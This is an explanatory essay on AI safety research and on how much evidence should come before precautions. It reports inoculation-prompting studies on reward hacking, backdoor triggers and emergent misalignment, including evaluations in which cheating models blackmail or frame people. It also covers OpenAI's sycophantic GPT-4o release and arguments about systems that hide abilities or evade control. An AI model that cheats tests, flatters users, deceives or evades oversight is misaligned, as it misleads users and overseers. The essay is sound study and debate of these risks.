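MacDiarmid and colleagues had more success when they told the models during training that cheating was acceptable, a method called *inoculation prompting*. The models still learned to cheat, but Dubiński and colleagues report that the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%, and that Anthropic has begun to use the method in training its Claude models.

MacDiarmid and colleagues think inoculation prompting works by breaking a link, learned from a model's initial training text, between cheating and bad behaviour in general. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) offer the related explanation that a behaviour is less surprising when an instruction already accounts for it, so training puts less pressure on the model to change everywhere. They trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters, with the added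 instruction "You always speak in Spanish". Without the instruction, the trained model answered in English, though often still in capitals.

The instruction has to match the fault to work well. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small model on programs that passed the one test they were shown but failed others. Telling the model to cheat in this way during training reduced the cheating afterwards. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to write in the language C#, did much worse. In another experiment, they trained a model on restaurant reviews in which every review that mentioned ambiance had a high score, so the model was likely to learn that ambiance meant a good review. Telling the model during training to favour reviews that mentioned ambiance largely prevented this. Telling it to favour reviews that mentioned food or shoe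 size helped much less.

Even a relevant instruction's effectiveness can depend on a single word. To stop a model agreeing with users' wrong answers to maths problems, Wichers and colleagues tried "Behave as if the above solution is correct", which worked. Changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it far less effective. They suggest choosing an instruction by testing how strongly each candidate brings out the fault before training, which doesn't require understanding why the wording matters. Instructions that brought out the fault more strongly tended to work better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four cases. The method failed in a fifth case because none of the instructions produced any cheating before training.

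A developer doesn't always need a precise description of the fault, however. Tan and colleagues found that one instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three sets of training data. One set consisted only of odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The researchers also planted a backdoor that made a model misbehave whenever it saw a particular string of characters. An instruction that described the assistant as evil only when it saw "an unusual token" largely disabled the backdoor without naming the string. Instructions that didn't mention a trigger were much less effective, so the researchers had to know that a trigger existed, but not what it was.

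### When inoculation fails

Other researchers have had mixed results with inoculation prompting. Jose and Stastny trained a Llama model on 103 programming problems with faulty tests that it could pass by cheating. They scored misalignment as the average of ten measures, including whether the model blackmails someone to stop a new monitoring system and whether it frames a colleague to expand its own role. Models that learned to cheat scored higher, but inoculated models scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny also cite a 2026 replication at the UK AI Security Institute that found no measurable benefit from the method on the models it tested.

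A practical drawback of inoculation is that the developer has to control the instructions during training, so Jose and Stastny tried to give the model the same idea beforehand. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents, including magazine-style articles, that presented reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model seemed to adopt this view, because it described reward hacking positively, defended it in debate and approved of its own cheating.

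The model that had seen the documents then learned to cheat and became more misaligned than models that had not seen them. Its misalignment scores in four training runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents. If the documents had made no difference, the four highest of the nine scores would all come from the runs with the documents about once in 126 times. Some of the increase was present before the model learned to cheat, mostly on the blackmail test, but the two groups still differed clearly when that test was excluded. The models with the documents also began cheating sooner, but that is unlikely to explain the result, because both groups ended up cheating nearly every time and misalignment stopped rising once they did.

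This measure backfired even though the researchers had identified the danger correctly. They were targeting the same fault as before, with an idea that had prevented it when included in the instructions, but they didn't know how the model would respond to the documents. They suspect that the documents strengthened the link between cheating and misbehaviour instead of weakening it. In a separate test, invented documents did create a new link, between reward hacking and judging actions by their consequences. The study covers one model, one set of tasks and one amount of training on documents, so a larger or better-designed set of documents might work.

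Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation can move a fault to another setting. They used training examples in which a model gives answers that fit Adolf Hitler's life, such as naming Wagner as its favourite composer. Without inoculation, models trained on these examples called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when the question used the same formatting as the examples. The researchers repeated the training ten times with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In seven of those runs, the model then called itself Hitler at most 1% of the time. But the models did so nearly every time when they were given the instruction again after training. Some also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

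These experiments differ from the training that MacDiarmid and colleagues used in ways that probably matter. Their model learned from its own attempts, through reinforcement learning, and reasoned in writing before answering. Dubiński and colleagues approximated each feature separately while training models to give wrong answers to trivia questions. With the training instruction present, misaligned answers fell from 21.6% to 11.6% when one model learned from its own answers instead of another model's. In a different model, they fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the training examples included reasoning. So the method may be safer in practice than the Hitler experiment suggests. But Dubiński and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning, so their results don't show how much of the fault would remain hidden there.

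### A release that passed its checks

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please *sycophancy*. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

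Before releasing the model, OpenAI ran automated tests of its mathematics, programming, conversation and personality. The safety tests that could stop a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and OpenAI also tested answers about subjects such as suicide and health. It also checks whether its most advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Experienced staff spent time talking to the new model, and a small number of users tried it.

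None of the tests OpenAI required for a release measured sycophancy, even though it knew about the hazard. The company had discussed the risk for some time, its written principles for the model discouraged flattery, and its researchers were studying related problems.

The trial with users had a worse flaw, because it relied partly on users' approval, which flattery can increase. OpenAI had recently begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and it thinks that this and other changes weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. It then judged the new model partly by the same ratings, so a high score could mean either that the model was more helpful or that it had learned to please.

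Some of the expert testers of an OpenAI model update thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were mostly concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI chose to release the update rather than hold it back, because users seemed to like it, and now calls that the wrong decision. The testers hadn't accurately identified the fault, but OpenAI could have delayed the release without knowing what it was, and the delay would have given it time to work out what was bothering them.

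OpenAI has since said it will block releases over behaviour problems even when the evidence is a matter of judgement. That seems sensible, but its account leaves out how often testers have had the same misgivings about updates that turned out to be harmless. Without that figure, we can't tell how many good releases the new policy would delay.

OpenAI's response is also evidence against the strong claim. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI was still investigating the cause when it published its account later that week. Restoring the previous version ended the exposure whatever the cause, because the company had kept a version it knew was better. The account doesn't include an estimate of the harm the update did in the meantime, and restoring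 an old version can't undo advice that people have already acted on.

The company has also added sycophancy to its release tests. The new test should catch the same fault next time, but it won't necessarily catch a different one. Similarly, the hospital in Erlangen could watch for a mistyped birthday once that error was on the list.

### Knowledge that goes out of date

An accurate assessment of one model may be wrong about the next. In 2019 OpenAI was worried about what people might do with GPT-2, an early language model, and held a dinner for researchers to discuss it. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher then at Google, attended to argue that the caution was unreasonable. Carlini (2025) says in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* that GPT-2 did no damage, but that he was "right for the wrong reasons". GPT-2 was harmless because it was incompetent, which was no reason to expect its successors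 to be harmless too.

By 2025 Carlini was worried about much more capable models. One of his examples is fraud in which a criminal researches a victim and then poses as the victim's boss or bank. This used to take hours or days of work, so it paid only against rich targets. He estimates that the cost of using a model has fallen a hundredfold in three years, which could make almost anyone worth attacking. The method would be the same, so someone who had studied it carefully in 2019 could still badly underestimate the danger.

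Carlini gives no evidence for his claim that GPT-2 did no damage, though few people would dispute that it did little harm. He doesn't think the people who worried about it were foolish. They were wrong about GPT-2 but right to think that later models could be dangerous.

Biological weapons are harder to assess, because a model that knows a lot of biology may still be little help in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups tried to learn skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence.

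Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

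The trial was too small to show that the fear was exaggerated. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the central tasks. So few people in either group completed them that, even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make the real task harder.

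The choice of test also affects how dangerous AI appears. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on biology problems at a computer, and access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Planners who relied on that result alone might expect AI to help an untrained attacker a great deal. The laboratory trial suggests that much of the difficulty lies outside such problems. Both of its groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show people how to handle cells.

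Even a much larger trial would have become dated quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models while the participants were still in the laboratory, and Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the trial ended. They mention newer systems designed for biology, expect people to get better at using AI, and warn against treating their findings as an estimate of the worst that advanced models could do. Anyone basing a safeguard on the trial would therefore need to schedule a repeat, just as a ship's surgeon needed to test each new supply of lime juice.

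### Fixing faults that somebody has described

AI systems may be able to do much of the work of reducing a fault once someone has described it and found a way to measure it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five AI agents up to 48 hours to work on each of ten known faults, including flattery, deception, reward hacking and revealing personal information. The agents read earlier research, proposed ways to retrain a small model, and compared the methods' scores on three to five public tests. A method failed if it made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

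The researchers withheld one test for each fault from the agents. The leading method beat the untrained model on all ten of these tests. The methods the researchers chose for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They reduced the faults but didn't eliminate them. In comparisons on flattery, for instance, the complete system closed 23% to 29% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score.

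Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety to propose methods. Each had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven faults that the people worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal. The people couldn't test and improve their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck.

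At the study's figure of about $4 an hour for each agent, five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, not counting the computers that trained the models. Eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200. If these figures hold for more advanced models, developers will be able to reduce many known faults cheaply.

Chen and colleagues say this doesn't help with faults nobody has described. Without a test, the agents have nothing to improve. A poor test is also a problem, since methods the agents developed against a single test didn't work reliably on others. The test that the researchers kept back for each fault shows that a method can work on new examples of that fault, but not how it affects other faults. Chen and colleagues warn that reducing one fault can make another worse. In an experiment on an early version of a commercial Claude model, they therefore had the agents work on all ten faults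 together and rejected any method that significantly worsened one of them.

A fault outside the ten could get better or worse without anybody noticing. Researchers could estimate how often this happens by having the agents work on nine of the faults while the tenth is hidden from them, measuring the hidden one, and repeating this until each of the ten had been hidden once. If the hidden fault usually improved, developers would have some reason to hope that their training also protects against dangers they haven't thought of. That hope would be weaker for faults unlike any of the ten, such as one that appears only after a model has worked on its own for days.

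*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research depends on judgements that no test can settle, such as whether a body of evidence shows that a new system is safe. AI agents could make the same mistake throughout such work, and both people and other agents could overlook it. Developers would then be confident in a dangerous system, even if no agent had tried to deceive them. Chen and colleagues avoided most of this problem by choosing faults with established tests, but somebody still had to decide that those tests measured the right thing.

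The tests suggest ways to reduce the number of faults that no one has described. Developers could train a model to predict the next generation's faults from those of earlier ones, and check its predictions against the historical record. They could also build a system that turns a few examples of a new fault into a reliable test. Such a system might have helped OpenAI in April 2025, when its testers had conversations that felt wrong but had no way to measure what was wrong with them. Someone would still have to notice the first examples. If the first example is a disaster, the test will come too late, and people will have to rely on measures that don't need one, such as releasing a model to a few users first and keeping the old version ready.

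## Should precautions against advanced AI wait for better evidence?

Releasing a model to a few users first helps only if its early failures are small enough to learn from. People who disagree about whether that will be true of much more capable AI also disagree about when to start preparing for it. Some researchers and economists would leave most of the preparation until the systems exist and their failures are visible, while others expect that evidence to arrive too late to use.

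### The case for waiting

In 2015 Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google and then the Chinese search company Baidu, said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People might be dying of pollution there in a few hundred years, he said in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". According to Fortune (2016), he repeated the comparison at a conference a year later and added that he didn't object to committees on the subject but didn't want to be on one.

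The comparison seems to be about how far off dangerous AI is, and Ng did think it might be hundreds or thousands of years away. He also said he couldn't see how to work on the problem productively, which is the better argument because it could hold even if the danger were close.

Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, made a similar point about engineering. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reports that he compared asking how to make advanced AI safe to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody had invented the turbojet yet, and engineers later made it extremely reliable. In an interview with TIME, he said that imagining hundreds of ways for a jet engine to fail takes little skill, while designing a reliable one takes expertise. TIME's editors added a note about the losses caused by the trial and error in developing jet engines.

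A plane crash kills the people on board, but it leaves engineers alive to study the wreckage and build a better aircraft. LeCun assumed that an AI failure would also leave people alive to learn from it, since AI would run in a data centre with an off switch and people wouldn't build a system they knew to be unsafe.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, Hanson, an economist, argues for putting off most work on precautions against advanced AI because people will know more later and the resources they save will grow in the meantime. He asks listeners to imagine giving people in the year 1000 the job of preventing nuclear war or social media addiction.

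Hanson's 2022 Overcoming Bias post, *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, gives the example of an AI system that schedules cars for a taxi firm. If the system stopped sending cars to passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. Firms and governments already guard against managers and generals who seize control, and competition limits what any of them can do. Hanson doesn't see why anyone should design controls for AI before seeing how it does the jobs in which losing control would matter.

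Hanson accepts one exception. If a very powerful system might appear suddenly, and nobody could influence it afterwards, only work done beforehand would help. If people expect such a system in about 200 years but think it equally likely to appear in any year, the chance that it appears next year is 1 in 200, which Hanson agrees is high enough to justify acting now. He doubts that the change will be this sudden, because most technology improves through many small steps. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply, treats the possible speed of the change as the main point of disagreement.

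In 2019 Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away. Conitzer (2026) writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that by November 2026 it had become very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers were sure AI wouldn't manage soon. This weakens the claim that the danger is too distant to matter. Hanson may still be right that people work best with a real system in front of them, but they now have many such systems, so his advice to wait for them has less force.

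Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, gives a different reason for caution in an interview with Wiblin. He warns that early laws could lock society into fighting rogue AI when the real problem is concentrated power. They might also regulate models by the computing power used to train them when it would be better to regulate companies. This is the oil-fire argument applied to legislation. It is a strong objection to laws that are hard to repeal, but a much weaker one to a law that expires after three years or only requires companies to report what they find.

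### How long would a solution take?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell answers Ng in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He argues that the right time to start depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. He also thinks Ng's comparison with Mars is the wrong one. Companies are already spending huge sums to build more capable AI, so the situation is more like planning to move the human race to Mars without considering what people will breathe there.

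Suppose a danger is equally likely to arrive in 10, 20 or 40 years, and safeguards against it take 15 years to develop. People who start now will be ready in two of the three cases, while people who wait 10 years will be ready in only one. But if those who wait know enough by then to finish the job in eight years, they will be ready in year 18, in time for the same two cases, and will have wasted less effort. So Russell's reply shows that distance alone isn't a reason to wait, but it doesn't show that waiting is always a mistake.

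The asteroid is also an easy case, because astronomers would know what was coming, when it would arrive and how it would do harm. Ng could agree to start work on the asteroid immediately and still not know where to begin with AI.

### Work that can start before the danger is clear

The philosopher Toby Ord offers an answer to that difficulty in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), which considers how the value of an hour's work depends on when someone does it. He describes people as nearsighted about time, since more distant threats are harder to make out. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may find that a different kind was the real danger, or that other researchers would have solved the problem anyway. This is a reason to leave specialised research until later.

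Other kinds of work are less valuable if postponed. People in a movement should find out early if it is heading in the wrong direction. Skills, money and political influence are useful for longer if acquired early, and people can apply them to whatever the danger turns out to be. An hour spent recruiting could produce a hundred hours of work later. Research may also have to go through many stages, each building on the last, although Ord was least sure how much this mattered.

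Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much. He gave these figures as illustrations. He also accepted that some early research is necessary to find out whether a danger is credible.

He later added an argument from Owen Cotton-Barratt for starting specialised research sooner. If the danger arrives early, few people will have worked on it by then, so each extra hour of research will count for more. An hour added to a thousand is likely to achieve more than an hour added to a million. So planners should put some extra effort into preparing for the danger to arrive sooner than they expect, even if they think that unlikely.

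Hanson rejects the argument for building up a field early. He thinks people should do that only shortly before they need the field, and that being wrong about the date by a factor of ten would make the effort absurd. But he and Ord agree that specialised work gains value as the danger gets closer, so much of their disagreement is about the date. The surveys Ord used gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2040 or 2050. On those dates, between a third and a half of the wait was over by 2026. Ord had recommended putting more effort into growth and direction for about a decade and then more into specific research, so by 2026 his own advice favoured that shift. In his more recent essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody should be sure when AI will transform the world, but that people can plan anyway.

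### Uncertainty is not evidence of safety

Some people think deep uncertainty is a reason to go ahead with AI. The economist Tyler Cowen (2023) argues that nobody could foresee how printing would change the world when it was new, and that AI is equally unpredictable. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific story about the future, including human extinction, is pretty unlikely. He supports alignment research and has paid for some. But he thinks people can't choose to keep the world as it is, because the long period of stability that most Americans have known is ending. Since people will face radical uncertainty in any case, he thinks they should go ahead with AI and get the benefits.

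Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because nobody can predict what will happen, it will be fine. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. People could list a hundred things the aliens might want, such as trade, converts or uranium, but that wouldn't make the chance of an attack 1%, because the items needn't be equally likely.

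History doesn't settle the matter either. Someone can say that none of a hundred major inventions has killed humanity, so the risk from the next one is about zero. Alexander answers that each time a more intelligent species has replaced its predecessor, the predecessor has died out, so the risk is about 100%. People who choose a set of past cases have to explain why AI belongs in it, and their conclusion depends mostly on that explanation.

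Alexander puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33%. He says someone with no information about a claim should give it a 50% chance, but his own objection about lists applies here too. Total ignorance doesn't lead to any particular number, because a person who knows nothing could divide the future into "extinction" and "no extinction" and give extinction 50%, or into extinction, a lesser disaster and no disaster, and give it about 33%.

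Alexander is right that Cowen can't infer from uncertainty that AI is safe. Cowen's stronger point, which Alexander's reply largely doesn't address, is that holding back also has unpredictable results. But Cowen doesn't apply his agnosticism consistently. He predicts that AI will bring immense benefits, help with other dangers to humanity and perhaps prolong American dominance. If the future is too uncertain for anyone to forecast disaster, it is hard to see how he can be so confident in these predictions.

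### Why the evidence may come too late

David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new but can't yet foresee what harm it will do. By the time they see the harm, the technology is so much a part of life that changing it is slow and expensive. The wells in Bangladesh followed this pattern. Testing for arsenic before digging the first few would have cost little, but by 1999 there were millions of wells to test, and families depended on them.

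Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies that people can correct once they learn more. His dilemma also applies to laws, which is why Ball worries about locking in a bad one. A legislature that acts early may be able to shape the technology but will know little about it. An industry may then develop around the rules.

Evidence about the most extreme danger, human extinction, may be even harder to get. Nobody should test directly whether AI would cause it, and even indirect experiments may require building more powerful AI, which would add to the danger if it is real. That leaves researchers with theoretical work. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what a theoretical model would need to contain to test one common argument for extinction. They don't say whether they think the argument is right.

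A rocket example illustrates the method. Suppose someone predicts that a rocket aimed at the Moon will miss because the Moon will have moved before it gets there. A model can leave out a great deal and still test this argument, but it must include the Moon's motion. For AI, the hypothesis is that a system pursuing almost any goal to the extreme would wipe out humanity. The table lists each step of the argument and what a model must include to test it.

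| Step in the argument | What the model must include |
|---|---|
| People can't specify exactly what they value | Happiness, harm and the like can't be ready-made parts of the model, such as buttons marked "help" and "harm" |
| A slightly wrong goal rewards taking the surroundings apart | The system can change or dismantle almost anything |
| Enough disruption kills everyone | Some outcome stands for human extinction |
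| A powerful enough system gets round any restriction | It has at least one way to do so, such as persuading others, copying itself, tampering with the restriction or using something its designers didn't know about |

The model's builders must also have tried to make it resemble the real world. For a rigorous proof, experts must be able to work out roughly the best strategy in the model for any goal that interests them. Nobody can do this for the real world, which has all the features in the table. Experts can often do it for simple games, but these lack most of the features.

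Kovarik and colleagues conclude that the danger might be "invisible" to current scientific methods, whether or not it exists. If so, neither side can win the argument by demanding proof from the other. The conclusion is tentative and concerns systems that can pursue a goal with unlimited power, which may be impossible to build. Kovarik and colleagues also allow that researchers might split the problem into parts and model them separately.

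Even when researchers can get evidence, they may have good reasons not to publish it. In 2011 the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term *information hazard* for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. The researchers who used a drug-design system to find chemical weapons produced good evidence that AI could be misused, but they also showed anyone who wants such weapons that the approach works. Planners who insist on a convincing public demonstration before they act may therefore be asking for something that makes the danger worse. But if only a few people see the evidence, everyone else has to take their word for it.

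### Would early accidents give a usable warning?

LeCun relies on trial and error to make AI safe, and Hanson expects clear signs of trouble before it is too late. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that such signs may not help much. When a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to find the probable causes, including a damaged wire near a leaky coolant pipe and the pure oxygen in the cabin. Six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI developers, by contrast, to alchemists who saw their colleagues go mad but didn't know that mercury was to blame.

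The contrast is a little too sharp. The alchemists could have learned something by comparing colleagues who handled mercury with those who didn't, just as doctors learned how babies should sleep without knowing the cause of sudden infant death. But such comparisons need many cases, and people have to survive to make them. If the first failure might also be the last, engineers would need the sort of understanding NASA had.

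A warning can also point to the wrong danger. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligent system wouldn't make a clumsy attempt that gave people time to stop it, so any disaster that serves as a warning will probably come from a weaker system. If a terrorist used AI to start an epidemic, companies could say that the real problem was misuse and that the world needed better AI to defend itself. People already have a similar disagreement about hacking. Conitzer writes that after a number of hacking incidents, nobody can deny that AI is a serious risk to computer security, but people still disagree about how much to blame the AI and how much the people who gave it instructions.

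People may also do nothing after a warning. Before COVID-19, some specialists feared that a virus would escape from a laboratory and start a pandemic. Scientists still dispute whether that happened in 2019, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the possibility alone should have been enough to stop research that makes viruses more dangerous. They say such research was continuing almost everywhere with few restrictions as of August 2025. They conclude that a warning is most useful to people who have already decided how to respond.

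Yudkowsky and Soares want the world to halt development of the most advanced AI, and they say people have shown little concern about the existing warning signs. That seems too bleak, since OpenAI took only days to withdraw a model that flattered users, and did so before it had worked out the cause. But it had earlier ignored a warning from its own testers. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine times before it exploded, and those successes made people more likely to neglect the engineers' concerns.

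### How much evidence should lawmakers ask for?

In the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, Yoshua Bengio and about a hundred other experts called the problem of timing the *evidence dilemma*, a term they kept in the 2026 edition. Lawmakers may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary if they act early, but if they wait for strong evidence, AI may advance too fast for them to prepare.

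American politicians had already argued about this in 2024 over SB 1047, a Californian bill meant to prevent catastrophes caused by the largest models. Members of Congress who opposed it wrote that there was little scientific evidence of such harms, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying that the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors took a more qualified view that year, saying that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before lawmakers adopt "highly committal" policies in response.

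*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) objects that evidence accumulates faster for some AI dangers than for others. Researchers can easily count a model's openly offensive statements about a group of people, for instance, but a model trained not to make such statements may still have subtler prejudices. Companies also decide what to disclose. Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023, although other developers could have learned from one. So lawmakers who wait for evidence will tend to act on dangers that are easy to measure and that companies are willing to discuss.

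Casper and colleagues also quote three calls for more evidence and ask the reader to guess the subject of each. One is from a doctor talking about tobacco in 1965, another is from a physicist writing about the climate in 1990, and the third is from the 2024 letter against the Californian bill. They also point out that five of the 17 people who wrote the 2024 article had undisclosed ties to companies.

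Those ties are a good reason to check the argument carefully, but they don't make it wrong. Tobacco is an uncertain guide to AI because people had been smoking for centuries and researchers could compare smokers with non-smokers, while the worst predictions about AI concern systems that don't exist yet. The comparison also uses industries that had denied real dangers, so it doesn't show how often a call for more evidence is justified.

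In practice the two sides want many of the same things. Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do from rules about how they must study and report the risks, and they list 15 goals that would help governments learn more. In 2025 Bommasani and another group of colleagues argued in *Science* that policy should help produce evidence faster as well as respond to it. A requirement to report accidents is useful even if AI turns out to be fairly safe, because lawmakers need to know that too. Ball's fear of solving the wrong problem also applies less to such a requirement, although someone still has to decide what counts as an accident.

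After his veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concludes that evidence can include simulations, theoretical predictions and comparisons with other industries, as well as observed harm. This is sensible, since a law that had to wait for observed harm couldn't prevent the first disaster of a new kind, but a simulation contains only the dangers its designers thought of.

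The source of the evidence also matters. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments on proposed rules in the United States, cites earlier research on companies that gain control over regulators by supplying large amounts of highly technical information. Regulators who ask for a lot of evidence but lack the staff to evaluate it could make it easier for companies to gain this control.

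### Deciding in advance what would trigger a precaution

One way to handle the dilemma is to agree now on what to do later. In an *if-then commitment*, a developer promises that if a model reaches a certain level on a test, the company will adopt a specified safeguard before going further. For example, a company might promise to protect a model's weights from theft and block requests about dangerous viruses if the model can help untrained people make one. People who expect such a model next year and people who think it will never exist can support the same promise, because it requires little of the company until a model reaches the threshold.

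The promise works only if the test detects the right danger early enough. Suppose a capability doubles every six months and becomes dangerous at a score of 100, while the safeguard takes nine months to build. The company has to start building at a score of about 35, because nine months is one and a half doublings. If it tests its models only every three months, it may notice up to three months late that a model has crossed the threshold, so it should set the threshold at 25. To calculate this, the company has to know roughly where the danger begins and how fast the capability is growing, but not how the model works.

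Choosing what to measure is harder. In a 2026 test, AI greatly improved novices' answers to biology problems on a computer, but an earlier trial found no clear benefit when novices worked in a laboratory. A company might have introduced safeguards if it had tied them to the computer test, but would have waited if it had tied them to the laboratory trial. A test may also understate a model's abilities, either because nobody has found the best way to use the model or because it has learned to hide what it can do.

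Developers can reduce this problem by deciding what to do when a test result is unclear. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against biological and other weapons because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them, though it hadn't established that it had. This rule is more cautious than waiting for proof, but it protects only against dangers the company has thought to test for. Such commitments are also largely voluntary, so a company can rewrite any it finds too expensive.

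A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It puts the burden of proof on the developer, rather than relying on a promise to act if a test detects danger. The developer might argue that the model isn't capable of serious harm, or that the controls around it would prevent harm even if the model acted to cause it. Engineers already write safety cases for nuclear plants and railways. An unclear test result therefore counts against releasing the model. But the argument normally works through a list of hazards, and hospital staff who carefully made such lists still missed about a third of the problems that their colleagues later reported.

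The law in Europe and California now combines a list of dangers with some duty to look for others. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A voluntary code of practice from 2025 names four of these: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign the code also agree to look for other systemic risks.

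California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a system that evades human control, or a serious crime or cyberattack that a system carries out with little human oversight. A danger that harmed millions of people slightly, or that built up over many incidents, would fall outside the definition. Both laws leave most of the search for dangers to developers, who know their models best but also have the most to lose from finding one.

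### Calls to slow down

In 2026 much of the argument about timing concerned *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system designs a better one, which then does the same. Companies had begun to pursue it. According to Conitzer, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Anthropic itself published a post encouraging people to work out how to slow or pause the technology.

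In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group at an event organised by FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit. The group's task was to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. One member withdrew because he couldn't imagine a reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions that ranged from better computer security to making sure AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes.

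Conitzer thinks they disagreed because they were imagining different outcomes. Some expected a stronger version of today's AI that would mostly act through computers. Others expected it to run factories and robots, but for reasons people could still follow. Still others thought it might see the world in ways people couldn't understand, as a dog can't understand whether its family should move to Japan or to Turkey. Better computer security might be enough in the first case but almost useless in the last. It would be very hard to write an if-then commitment for such a group, because its members didn't agree on what to test for.

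Conitzer also uses game theory to examine the common argument that someone else will go ahead anyway. In the model, two parties each choose whether to start a project. Starting one brings a benefit of 1 to the party that starts it, and each project causes an expected harm of *r* to each party. The harms from two projects may add up, or the second project may add no further harm, for instance because such projects either always end humanity or never do.

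| Expected harm *r* | If the harms add up | If a second project adds no harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Each does best to start, and both gain | Each does best to start, and both gain |
| 3/4 | Each does best to start, and both lose | Each does best to start, and both gain |
| 3/2 | Each does best to hold back | Each does best to copy the other |

In the last case, Conitzer compares the parties to neighbours who both like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one is going to light candles regardless, the other loses nothing by doing the same, since a flammable house will burn down anyway. But both would much prefer no candles, and once each trusts the other to hold back, neither has a reason to start. So both sides have a strong reason to seek an agreement first, and "they will do it anyway" is a good argument for joining in only when the other side can't be persuaded.

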